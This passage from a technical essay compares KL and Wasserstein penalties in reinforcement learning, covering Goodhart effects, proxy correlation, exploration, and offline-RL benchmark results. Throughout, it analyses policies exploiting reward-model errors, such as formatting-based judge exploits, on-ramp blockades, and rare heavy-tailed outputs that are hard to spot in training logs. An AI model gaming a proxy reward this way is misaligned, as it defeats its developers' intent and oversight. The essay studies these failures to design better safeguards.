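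Proposition 1 restates the support constraint, that any finite limit on KL keeps the trained policy inside the behaviour policy's support. But staying inside the support doesn't guarantee a small KL. Two normal distributions with variance 1 both have the whole real line as their support, yet if their means are 10 apart, the KL divergence is 50 nats.

Every positive limit on W2 allows some policy that leaves the behaviour policy's support, unless that support is already the whole action space (Proposition 2). The proof moves the probability in a small ball of actions just inside the edge of the support to a ball of the same size just outside. If the ball holds probability p and moves a distance d, squared W2 is at most p·d², so a short enough d keeps W2 within any limit.

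The proof uses a short move, but the same product allows a long one if the probability is small. A squared-W2 limit of 1 allows a 1% chance of an action at distance 10, or a 0.01% chance of one at distance 100. A W1 limit of 1 allows 10% and 1% at those distances. If a robot picks a new action many times a second, with a 1% chance of a wild movement each time, the chance of at least one in 100 independent actions is 63%.

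A fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the reference tends to allow a distant exploit with small probability. Under a Wasserstein penalty, making an exploit rarer doesn't make it more worthwhile, because the gain in proxy reward and the penalty shrink in proportion. The best policy still moves all of an output's probability or none of it.

The less often the policy produces an exploit, the smaller the KL penalty per unit of probability. Raising an output from reference probability q to a small probability p adds roughly p · log(p/q) to the penalty, which is log(p/q) per unit of probability and falls as p does.

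### Near or far, inside or outside

Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit either with probability 0.001 or never, and that the exploit lies either 0.1 or 10 away from everything else the reference produces. A policy that always produces the exploit then has these penalties, before multiplication by β:

| Exploit | KL (nats) | W1 | Squared W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the support, near | 6.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
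| Inside the support, far | 6.9 | 10 | 100 |
| Outside the support, near | infinite | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Outside the support, far | infinite | 10 | 100 |

Compared with KL, a Wasserstein penalty is weakest against a near exploit outside the support. At β = 1, any proxy gain above 0.01 outweighs the squared W2 penalty on this exploit. Ackermann and colleagues give the example of a language-model judge that assigns a high reward to a wrong answer because of its formatting. Such an answer may differ by only a few characters from one the reference would write. A ground cost based on meaning weakens the penalty further, because formatting barely changes the meaning and so adds almost no penalty.

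A KL penalty is weakest against exploits that the reference policy can produce but that lie far from its usual outputs. An output with reference probability 0.001 adds at most 6.9 nats to the penalty, however far away it is, and less if the trained policy produces it only some of the time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulation in which self-driving cars earn a proxy reward for the average speed of all vehicles. The cars learn to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramp waits. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely. But if a reference policy did so one time in a thousand, KL would penalise the blockade no more than a harmless manoeuvre of the same rarity. A Wasserstein penalty with a ground cost based on how long cars stand still would penalise the blockade more.

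Exploits inside the support and near the reference policy's usual outputs incur a small Wasserstein penalty and a KL penalty of at most 6.9 nats, so a small β lets them through in both cases. KL always blocks exploits that are outside the support and far from those outputs. Under Wasserstein, a reward model with no upper limit on its scores can give such exploits enough reward to outweigh the penalty at any distance.

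### Rare outputs with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case in which the KL limit is infinite. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding s shrinks more slowly than exp(−t·s) for every t > 0. If the error e is heavy-tailed under the reference, E_ref[exp(t·e)] is infinite for every t > 0, and so is the KL limit.

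Policies that behave this badly do exist, so the bound isn't infinite merely because it is loose. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL below ε. One way to build such a policy is to raise the total probability of outputs scoring above a threshold s to c/s, for some constant c. With c = 10, these outputs contribute at least 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever the threshold. The table compares the KL this requires when the reference's probability of exceeding s is s⁻³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ˢ (not heavy-tailed).

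| Threshold s | New probability of exceeding s | KL with tail s⁻³ | KL with tail e⁻ˢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to make the same contribution to the proxy reward falls almost to zero as the threshold rises, while with the exponential tail it stays at about 10 nats.

If the true reward has light tails, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference must also have almost the same average true reward, so these policies can have an enormous proxy reward and no real improvement. The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, since it means here that training has gained nothing, not that the average true reward has collapsed. If the true reward is heavy-tailed, however, the theorem does not bound how far its average could fall.

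A blog version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, points out that such a policy is difficult to recognise from samples because it behaves like the reference almost all the time. A reader objected that training would have to encounter the extreme rewards to learn from them, and that anyone watching the rewards would notice such outliers. The reply accepted this for current methods and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but added that people might not be able to observe the internal workings of future training methods. The objection is strong for huge rewards that stand out in a log file, but much weaker if the error comes from many moderately overrated outputs.

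The result has other limits. Outputs of bounded length have a finite number of possible scores, so no real reward model is heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Capping the reward also removes the problem, though a cap has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. Their best machine-optimised text had a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the reference policy, so producing it 1% of the time adds 13.35 nats of KL and raises the average proxy reward by only about 0.02.

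Light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound. They doubt that independence holds in practice. One of their counterexamples models optimisation as keeping only outputs above a proxy threshold. The error averages zero at every level of true reward but varies only where the true reward is mediocre, so a very high threshold selects mediocre outputs.

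A Wasserstein penalty limits the exploitation of some heavy-tailed reward errors. Suppose the outputs are real numbers, the reference policy has the s⁻³ tail, and the error equals the output. The error then has slope 1, so any policy that raises the average error by 10 must be at a W1 distance of at least 10 from the reference policy. The same increase is possible with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

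A Wasserstein penalty can fail in a similar way if the reward error grows fast enough with distance. Under a squared-W2 budget of 1, a policy can give probability 1/d² to an output at distance d. If the error there is d³, that output adds d to the average error, which has no upper limit on an unbounded space. This doesn't depend on the reference's tails, so it can happen even when the error is light-tailed on the reference's own outputs.

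### When people have checked the proxy only on the reference's behaviour

Designers usually trust a proxy because it agrees with what they want on behaviour they have seen. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this by calling a proxy *correlated* if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Outside those states and actions, the two rewards may differ by any amount.

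Their main theorem uses the *χ² divergence*, which is the average of π(x)/π_ref(x) under the trained policy, minus 1. For any policy that satisfies the support constraint,

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

where σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. The proof splits the standardised proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ² on the reference's outputs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift in its average to its standard deviation times √χ².

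This argument needs only a finite variance, so it works for many heavy-tailed distributions where KL fails. For the policies with the s⁻³ tail in the table, χ² is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one, while KL shrinks towards zero. A policy that always produces an output with reference probability 0.001 has a √χ² of about 32. With a correlation of 0.9, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if that output's proxy score is more than 13.8 standard deviations above the reference's average.

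In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also favour χ² for learning from a fixed set of human preferences. They show that χ², unlike KL, measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's outputs carries over to another policy.

The theorem does not help with a Wasserstein penalty, because χ² is infinite outside the support and correlation on the reference's behaviour implies nothing about other outputs. In the three-output example, which is an extreme case, the proxy is exactly right about A and B, so ρ = 1, but the true reward of the Wasserstein optimum at β = 1 is −6.4 if C is the exploit. The theorem also cannot guarantee an improvement that requires new outputs, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a policy inside the support improves both rewards but the guaranteed gain is never positive.

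The paper also shows that penalties on individual actions can miss harm that accumulates. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that penalties that compare only action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement, for a broad family of penalties that includes KL and χ².

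In the proof, the reference policy has a small probability at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, with no way back. Suppose the reference leaves 1% of the time, the trained policy leaves 2% of the time, and future rewards are discounted by 1% per step. The discounted time in the good state falls by about a third, though the KL per step there is only 0.004 nats. A Wasserstein penalty on actions has the same weakness, since only 1% of the probability moves. The paper's remedy is to compare *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that the policies visit. For a language model that writes one reply to one prompt, this is the same as comparing actions.

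The experiments fit the theory, though the advantage of χ² for language models is small. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The reference scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, a gap smaller than the spread of the KL results across random seeds. In the diabetes simulation, what the penalty was applied to mattered much more. Both penalties improved on the reference when applied to occupancy measures, but neither did when applied to actions. The study did not include a Wasserstein penalty.

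### Training as a search for adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change, often too small for people to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train classifiers to resist such inputs. For each training example y, their method looks for the x that maximises

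loss(x) − γ · c(x, y)

where γ is a penalty weight, and then adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss at x. If we replace the loss with the proxy reward and γ with β, this is exactly the rule T(y) for the best policy under a Wasserstein penalty. Each reference output is the starting point of an attack on the reward model, and the best policy consists of the results.

Sinha and colleagues use each successful attack to repair the classifier, whereas ordinary reward training leaves the reward model unchanged and teaches the policy to reproduce the attack. Sinha and colleagues value Wasserstein distance because it covers distributions with a different support from the data, and so offers some robustness to unseen inputs. When a policy is maximising a flawed reward, the same coverage is a hazard because it can let the policy exploit reward errors outside the reference policy's support.

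They also show that if the loss is smooth and the penalty is large compared with the loss's curvature, the search for the worst case has a single peak, and following the slope uphill finds it. With a smaller penalty there may be many peaks, and for networks built from ReLUs (a common component with a sharp corner), finding the worst case is NP-hard. A weak penalty therefore permits worse exploits, but training may not find them.

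The analogy with image classification fails when a small change to a reply can really improve it. A change too small to see leaves an image's correct label unchanged, so any change in the model's answer is an error. But correcting one digit in a reply can make a wrong maths answer right, and the higher score is then deserved. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, a move of length d can raise it by at most L·d, and any score gain beyond that is error. For maths answers with a ground cost that counts changed characters, L is so large that this test detects almost no errors.

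Searching directly for a high-scoring input is also a poor guide to what training will find. An attacker can search using the reward model's gradients, while reinforcement learning usually learns from outputs that the current policy happens to sample. The optimised text in Kwa and colleagues' experiment has a log-probability of about −1,340 nats under the reference, so sampling from the reference would never produce it. A policy could still reach such a text through a series of small changes if each one raised the score.

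## Does a finite price help deterministic policies and exploration?

A *deterministic policy* always produces the same output in the same situation. When the reward is known and the system can observe the full state, some deterministic policy is as good as any random one, so a designer who trusts the reward may want training to produce a deterministic policy. A KL penalty can rule out such a policy for a robot, but not for a language model.

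### The penalty for always doing the same thing

Suppose the reference policy has a density over a continuous range of motor commands, so each exact command has probability zero. A policy that always sends one exact command then has an infinite KL divergence from the reference, even if the reference's density is highest at that command. The divergence is infinite because the policy puts all its probability on a single command, not because that command is outside the reference's support.

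Nearly deterministic policies have a large but finite KL. Suppose the reference and the trained policy are normal distributions with the same mean, and the reference has a standard deviation of 1. The KL divergence is 1.8 nats when the trained policy's standard deviation is 0.1 and 6.4 nats when it is 0.001. Each further tenfold narrowing adds about 2.3 nats per motor command, or 39 nats for a simulated humanoid with 17 of them. A designer can still get a precise policy by making β small, but this also weakens the penalty on every other departure from the reference.

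The KL is infinite only because the commands are continuous. If the reference chose among 1,000 equally likely settings instead, always choosing the same one would give a KL of only 6.9 nats. Text is also discrete. A policy that always writes the reply y has a KL of −log π_ref(y), which is about 22 nats for a 100-token reply whose tokens have a typical reference probability of 0.8. Developers can also make a language model deterministic after training by always taking its most likely next token. So a finite penalty helps deterministic policies mostly when actions are continuous.

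The Wasserstein penalty is finite for a policy that always chooses one action a. Because such a policy has only one possible coupling with the reference, the squared W2 distance is the mean squared distance from a to the reference's actions. This equals the reference's variance plus the squared distance from a to the reference's mean. In the example with standard deviation 1, always sending the mean command gives a squared W2 of 1, and always sending a command 3 units from the mean gives 10.

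A finite penalty makes deterministic policies possible but not necessarily optimal. If the reward is −9β(a − m)², where m is the best command, the squared W2 optimum moves each reference command nine tenths of the way to m. This reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, compared with 0.23 for the KL optimum. The W1 optimum is deterministic if the reward falls by more than β for each unit of distance from m, because every reference command then moves exactly to m.

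Squared W2 can also favor a bad deterministic policy. Suppose a car's reference policy steers around an obstacle, going left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time. Always steering right has a squared W2 of 2, while always driving straight ahead (0) has a squared W2 of 1, so the deterministic policy with the smallest penalty hits the obstacle. W1 is 1 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. If left, straight and right were the only options, KL would be 0.69 nats for always steering right and infinite for always driving straight ahead.

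### Is the penalty in TD3+BC Wasserstein or KL?

Offline reinforcement learning already uses this mean squared distance under another name. TD3+BC (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) trains a deterministic policy to maximise the estimated value of its action minus the squared distance between that action and the one in the dataset. The average of this squared distance over the behaviour policy's actions in a state is exactly the squared W2 distance between the two policies in that state. Because one of the policies is deterministic, there is only one possible coupling between them, so the method doesn't need to compute it.

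Yet Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, whose own method uses a W2 penalty, list TD3+BC among the methods with a KL penalty. They write the imitation term of this family of methods as a log-likelihood, the log-probability that the trained policy gives to the dataset's action. For a normal policy with mean μ and fixed standard deviation σ,

−log π(a) = (a − μ)²/(2σ²) + a constant

so fitting by likelihood and fitting by squared distance are the same thing, apart from a constant factor that β can absorb. Park and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that KL may stop being indifferent to distance when the policy is normal.

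The KL in this reading also runs in the opposite direction from the KL penalty defined at the start. Averaging −log π(a) over the dataset gives KL(π_ref || π) plus a constant. This KL is infinite when the trained policy gives zero density to actions the reference policy takes, but it doesn't rule out new actions. A Gaussian policy has positive density everywhere, so it never excludes an action the reference takes. TD3+BC therefore has no support constraint under either reading.

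Both readings lead to the same training, so TD3+BC's results can't show which is right. The W2 reading seems the better description because it applies directly to the deterministic policy, while the likelihood reading requires assuming noise that the policy doesn't have. Either way, a method labeled W2 beating TD3+BC isn't evidence that W2 is better than KL.

### Limiting each update by transport cost

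Terpin and colleagues argue for their algorithm, OT-TRPO, on the grounds that the KL between different deterministic policies is infinite. OT-TRPO replaces the KL limit in TRPO, a standard method that restricts how far each update may move from the current policy. They illustrate the problem with a small grid world that has a cliff. The current policy and the best policy differ in one state, where the current policy goes down and the best one goes right. The transport distance between the two policies is the ground cost between these actions, weighted by how often the policy visits the state. The KL is infinite, so they conclude that TRPO can never reach the best policy from there, however loose its limit.

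This conclusion depends on the direction of the KL. It holds if the KL averages over the new policy's actions, as in the KL penalty. But TRPO's limit, as the survey by Zhu and colleagues writes it, averages over the current policy's actions. In the grid world, this KL equals −log of the probability that the new policy gives to going down. A limit of 0.01 nats in that state allows the new policy to go right about 1% of the time, and later updates can raise this towards 100%. The more serious obstacle, which a transport limit doesn't remove, is that a policy that always goes down never tries going right, so it collects no evidence that right is better.

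Each round of OT-TRPO has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the advantage of the actions it took.
2. Find the penalty weight β that corresponds to the distance limit. This takes only a search over one number, because the problem is convex in β.
3. Change the policy so that it favours actions with a high advantage minus β times the ground cost.

In theory, the last step considers every possible action, which takes too much computation when actions are continuous. The version in the experiments therefore uses a Gaussian policy with a fixed variance and learns only its mean. In each visited state, it compares only two actions, the current mean and the one the policy sampled.

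This simplification removes most of the contrast with KL. Two normal policies with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart have a squared W2 of d² and a KL of d²/(2σ²). If the ground cost is squared distance, limiting one therefore limits the other, and both are always finite. Any gain in the continuous tasks must then come from how OT-TRPO calculates its updates.

Terpin and colleagues averaged their results over 10 runs per task. In the continuous tasks, OT-TRPO generally matched the best alternative, and in one, a simulated swimmer, it improved performance by more than 50%. In the discrete tasks, it beat the earlier transport-based algorithm of Song and colleagues, which had exceeded its distance limit in 72% of updates on a taxi-driving task. Terpin and colleagues credit the improvement to the way they split tied probability.

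They also prove a limit on how much an update can lower the return, but this limit depends on the largest error in the estimated advantages across all actions, including those the policy has never tried. If the algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step, an error of 0.01 anywhere weakens the guarantee by 2 units of return.

Later methods mostly still move actions through space, but with a less strict limit. *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (Pfau, Davies and colleagues, 2025) derives an update from the steepest way to improve a policy when W2 measures the distance travelled. According to Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), though, the implemented algorithm limits its steps with a KL penalty. Their own paper, *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient*, keeps a squared W2 penalty on each step and proves that the method converges at a linear rate, so the remaining error shrinks by at least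 a constant factor each round. Terpin and colleagues left the convergence of OT-TRPO open.

All of these methods measure distance from the current policy, so a policy can end up any distance from where it started. This kind of limit therefore can't replace a penalty for moving away from a fixed, trusted reference.

### Permission is not discovery

A penalty determines which outputs are worth producing once the learner knows their rewards. Discovering outputs is a separate problem, because the learner has to come across an output, or have some other way to estimate its reward, before it can tell whether the output is worth producing.

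In the three-output example, the Wasserstein optimum at β = 1 produces C with probability 0.7. But a learner that starts as the reference policy and learns only from its own samples never produces C, so it never observes C's proxy reward of 5. If the starting policy gives C a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss it, whichever penalty is used.

How much this matters depends on how the learner uses its samples. Most reinforcement learning, including most training of language models, uses *score-function gradients*. The learner samples an output, gets a single number for how good it was, and raises or lowers the output's log-probability accordingly. Outputs it never samples contribute nothing to the gradient, but they may still become more likely, since raising a Gaussian policy's probability at one command also raises it at commands slightly further out.

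With continuous actions, the learner can also train a *critic*, a model that estimates the long-run value of each action, and follow the slope of its estimates. If the estimated value increases as a sampled command gets larger, the update makes the command larger, possibly moving it to one that no policy has tried. The slope is only as accurate as the critic, which learned from sampled commands. An online learner soon tries the new command and can correct a mistake, but an offline learner can't, so its policy exploits the critic's errors. A language model cannot adjust a sampled token slightly in this way, because tokens are discrete.

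Pfau and colleagues combine random sampling with gradients through the action, and they analyze a normal policy over a one-dimensional action a. When the value is −a²/2, which is highest at zero, each update shrinks the mean and standard deviation in proportion to their size, so repeated updates would make the policy deterministic. When the value is a²/2, both grow instead, and the policy spreads out.

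### The case for a finite price, and the reply

These formulas are a good argument that Wasserstein geometry helps a policy that is already nearly deterministic. The Wasserstein step moves the mean by the average slope of the value. The corresponding KL step, known as the natural gradient, multiplies that slope by the policy's variance, so at a standard deviation of 0.1 it is a hundredth as large. KL is large for even a small shift of a narrow distribution, so a nearly deterministic policy moves slowly under it.

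A finite penalty also helps a learner keep what it finds. Suppose the learner does find C, whose reference probability is one in a million. At β = 1, the KL penalty pushes C's probability back down to about 36 in a million, while the Wasserstein penalty lets it rise to 0.7. Once the policy produces C regularly, it can sample variations of C, some of which may be even better. The Wasserstein penalty can therefore lead to more discovery, but only after a first success.

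Neither argument explains how the learner would cross a gap. Suppose the value has a small peak of 1 at zero and a tall peak of 10 at 5, with a valley between them. At β = 0.1, moving a command from zero to 5 raises the reward by 9 and the squared W2 penalty by only 2.5, so the best policy chooses 5. But the slope near zero leads back to zero, and a normal policy centred there with standard deviation 1 samples a command above 5 only about three times in ten million. Pfau and colleagues show a milder case, in which their method finds two equal peaks when the policy starts out symmetrical. If the policy started entirely on one side, no slope would lead it to the other peak.

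A Wasserstein penalty can also hinder exploration, since it can penalise a rare but distant output inside the support much more than KL does. The two supposed benefits of a finite penalty, allowing deterministic policies and helping exploration, also conflict. A deterministic policy tries only one action per state, which is why Pfau and colleagues describe the restriction to such policies as an obstacle to exploration.

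Methods built on Wasserstein distance therefore add randomness from another source. In each round, *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* first moves actions up the critic's slope and then adds normally distributed noise. The noise comes from an entropy bonus with weight τ and has variance τ/β, where β is the weight on the squared W2 penalty. A stronger penalty therefore reduces both the size of the moves and the noise in each round.

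Lv, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning*, change the penalty's target to the best behaviour among the learner's own past actions. They limit the W2 distance to that behaviour only where the critic rates it above the current policy. The penalty then helps preserve good actions found by chance, but something else still has to produce them. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the better exploration of a W2-penalised method for training generative models to sampling from the current policy, and says the penalty is there to prevent collapse.

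### Evidence from fine-tuning robots

*ReinFlow* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It fine-tunes robot *flow policies* that have already learned from demonstrations. These policies draw random noise and turn it into an action over a few deterministic steps. Because the steps are deterministic, the policies explore little and their action probabilities are hard to compute. ReinFlow adds noise of a learned size to every step during training and removes it afterwards. Rewards were often higher without the noise, which supports the idea that less random policies work better after training, even though training needs the randomness.

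One experiment on a simulated humanoid compares an entropy bonus of weight 0.03 with W2 penalties of several weights for moving away from the pre-trained policy. With a strong W2 penalty, the policy's performance stayed close to the level it had learned from demonstrations. As the weight fell, the policy found better ways to move, and its learning curve approached the one for the entropy bonus. The paper concludes that the W2 penalty is generally unnecessary and sets its weight to zero by default. With the entropy bonus and no W2 penalty, the average return on this task rose from 1,926 to 5,076 for one type of flow policy and from 2,122 to 4,749 for another.

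This is evidence that a finite penalty can still be too large. It is little evidence of how W2 compares with KL, since no run used a KL penalty towards the pre-trained policy. The comparison with entropy is also uneven, because an entropy bonus rewards variety while a W2 penalty discourages departure from the pre-trained policy. The penalty in the experiment is also an upper bound on squared W2. It compares the two policies' actions from the same starting noise, so it would penalize a policy that only swapped which noise led to which action, even though that policy's W2 distance from the original would be zero.

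Noise had a larger effect than any penalty. On a simulated four-legged robot, injected noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left the reward near its starting level. With noise above a certain threshold, the robot quickly found policies about three times as good, and further changes in the noise mattered less. However, less noise helped on complex tasks and for policies that started out weak.

An assembly task in the same paper shows that a policy can fail to find a better method even when no penalty holds it near the pre-trained policy. The robot was trained without a W2 penalty and got a reward only for completing the task. A policy pre-trained on 100 demonstrations improved from a 25% success rate to 77%. One pre-trained on 16 demonstrations started at 3% and fell to zero in all three runs, because it succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes.

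*Iterative Refinement of Flow Policies in Probability Space for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found much less sensitivity to the penalty's weight. On a task where a robot arm moves a can, weights of 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 5 on the W2 term produced similar success rates over 10 runs, all better than the pre-trained policy's. The method trains in a series of small local updates, which may explain the difference, because resetting the reference weakens a squared W2 penalty.

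No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the penalty's effect on exploration. Such an experiment would have to compare KL and Wasserstein penalties towards the same fixed reference, with the same policy type, noise and method of computing gradients. It would also have to record separately how often each learner first reaches a good output outside the reference's usual range, and how often it keeps producing that output afterwards. Final returns alone don't show whether a learner never found the better behaviour or found it and was pulled back.

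## What happened when control policies were trained under Wasserstein penalties?

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a critic trained only on the dataset's actions. The critic's estimates of long-run value are a proxy reward, and they can be badly wrong for other actions. After training, researchers can run the policy in a simulator and measure its true return, which makes the field a good place to see which exploits a penalty fails to prevent.

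*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the critic's errors grow. The critic's target for an action is the immediate reward plus its own estimate for the best action in the next state. If the critic overestimates the value of an action missing from the data, taking the maximum selects that action, and the error spreads to the values of actions in the dataset. Those inflated values then raise the estimates for other missing actions. Each round adds to the error, sometimes until the values diverge, and no new experience corrects it.

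In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) ran soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, on fixed datasets with no penalty for leaving the behaviour policy. It did well on one of four simulated robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot, its returns were negative on four datasets, and its values overflowed on a fifth. Even among runs with a penalty, the critic's values predicted the true return poorly.

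They therefore chose each method's settings, including β, by its true return in the simulator. Many of the experiments below also tune this way, which inflates every method's results. Someone with only the dataset and the critic would have to choose β without knowing the true return.

### The 2019 comparison found no clear winner

Wu and colleagues collected five datasets per robot, each with a million steps, from a partly trained policy with different amounts of added noise. They then trained new policies with the same actor-critic framework and different penalties.

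They estimated W1 using its *dual form*, which defines W1 as the largest possible gap between the average of a function g under one policy and its average under the other, where g can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. In *adversarial training*, a second network, the *discriminator*, learns a g that makes this gap large while the policy learns to shrink it. KL has a dual form too, so they tested KL both with a discriminator and directly, using the probability densities of the trained policy and of a clone of the behaviour policy. The fourth penalty, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares samples by their similarity and also stays finite outside the support.

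These are the true returns averaged over the five datasets, for the version that also subtracts the penalty from the critic's targets:

| Robot | Partly trained policy | No penalty | KL, direct | KL, discriminator | W1, discriminator | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | below 0 | 2,561 | 2,411 | 2,487 | 2,684 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 5,883 | 6,169 | 6,193 | 5,987 | 6,300 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 453 | 2,389 | 1,908 | 1,957 | 2,036 |
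| Walker2d | 1,439 | 140 | 3,096 | 3,147 | 2,795 | 3,090 |

W1 performs 3% to 18% worse than direct KL on every robot. But when both penalties are estimated with a discriminator, each performs better on two robots, so the way W1 was estimated probably explains part of its deficit. When the penalty applies only to the policy and not to the critic's targets, W1 is within about 6% of direct KL on every robot. Wu and colleagues conclude that no penalty is consistently better.

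That conclusion depends on careful tuning. They tried six learning rates and five penalty weights for each method. They warn that reusing MMD's best settings for KL would have made KL look worse than it is. The penalties that use discriminators were more sensitive to these settings.

The experiment is also a weak test of what happens outside the support. The policy networks squashed Gaussian actions into the range the motors allow, so a cloned policy gives positive density to every allowed action. KL was therefore always finite, and the support constraint excluded no actions. Wu and colleagues briefly tried penalties designed only to match supports and saw no clear benefit. They suspect that noise in the data mainly leads to more varied states, while the actions in any one state vary little.

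### Q-DOT moves the dataset's actions

Omura, Mukuta and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, compute a squared W2 penalty without a discriminator. Their method, Q-DOT, trains three things together:

1. A critic that learns only from dataset actions. It uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), an earlier method that estimates the value of a state from the better actions the dataset contains there. A lopsided squared error does this: with the setting used for walking robots, underestimates count 0.7 and overestimates 0.3. The critic's targets never involve an action missing from the data.
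2. A map that moves each dataset action a to a new action a′. The map is the gradient of a network whose output is convex in the action. Training maximises the critic's value of a′ minus β times the squared distance from a to a′.
3. An ordinary policy that imitates the moved actions, with more weight on those that have a high advantage. The robot needs this policy because the map takes a dataset action as its input, and there isn't one in a new state.

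The method uses a convex network because of a theorem by Brenier. If the behaviour policy has a density, mapping its actions through the gradient of a convex function produces the new distribution with the smallest possible average squared movement. That average therefore equals squared W2, and computing it requires no search over couplings.

This restriction costs nothing in principle, because the best policy under squared W2 already has this form. It moves y to the x that maximises r(x) − β|x − y|², which equals

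−β|y|² + [ r(x) − β|x|² + 2β x·y ]

For each x, the bracket is linear in y. Its maximum over x is therefore convex in y, and the gradient of that maximum is 2β times the x that attains it. So Q-DOT's map can in principle learn the optimal rule T(y), with the critic as the reward.

The critic trains only on dataset actions, but training the map still relies on the critic's values for new ones. The policy can therefore exploit the critic's errors by shifting toward new actions whose values are too high. The errors don't compound, because those overestimates can't inflate the critic's later targets.

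D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, scores a random policy at about 0 and an expert at about 100. The locomotion tasks involve walking robots, AntMaze sends a four-legged robot through a maze, and the kitchen tasks use a robot arm. The totals are:

| Method | Locomotion (9 tasks) | AntMaze (6 tasks) | Kitchen (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 466.7 | 100.2 | 154.5 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 | 159.8 |
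| Q-DOT | 712.4 | 382.0 | 178.3 |
| W1 with discriminator | 480.1 | 243.3 | 50.4 |

(The nine locomotion scores for W1 add up to 484.4, not the printed 480.1.)

IQL and Q-DOT learn values in the same way. IQL then imitates the dataset's actions, weighting each by the exponential of its advantage, as the optimal policy under a KL penalty does. Q-DOT applies the same weighting but moves the actions first. Because this Wasserstein step is the main difference between the two methods, the gap in their performance roughly measures what it adds to a KL-style policy.

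Q-DOT improves little on IQL here. It gains about 2 points per locomotion task and less than 1 per AntMaze task. If errors on different tasks are independent, Q-DOT's AntMaze total has a standard error of about 9.5, more than twice its gain of 4. The kitchen gain of 18.5 comes from a single task, where Q-DOT scored 25 points more than IQL. On another kitchen task, it scored 8 points less. Q-DOT also had an extra setting to tune, and the IQL scores come from an earlier paper.

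In Hopper and Walker2d, the map moved actions from low-reward trajectories further than those from high-reward ones, as the theory predicts. This pattern was not clear in HalfCheetah, which Omura and colleagues attribute to the critic's failure to identify better actions.

### Why did the adversarial version do so badly?

Omura and colleagues gave their adversarial W1 method the same kind of critic as Q-DOT. The method's actions sometimes strayed far from the dataset's, so the researchers also tried penalty weights of 100, 225 and 400, beyond the original range of 0.3 to 30. The larger weights did not solve the problem. The best weights were still 3 for locomotion, 1 for AntMaze and 30 for the kitchen.

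The worst results were on datasets that contain successful behaviour, where staying close to the data would have been enough. On the Hopper dataset that mixes medium and expert behaviour, the adversarial method scored 17.6 and plain imitation scored 52.5. In one kitchen task, the adversarial method scored 4.2 and imitation scored 65.0.

This looks like the risk of a finite penalty, which can be too small to keep the policy from moving to a distant action that the critic overrates. Under W1, once the value rises by more than β per unit of distance, the best policy moves as far as it can. A low β could therefore produce this kind of straying.

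Poor estimation of the distance seems the better explanation, though. An exact W1 penalty makes the behaviour policy optimal when its weight β is above the critic's steepest slope. Unless that slope exceeded 400, the largest weight should have brought the method back to roughly the level of plain imitation. But Omura and colleagues report poor scores on these datasets even at large weights.

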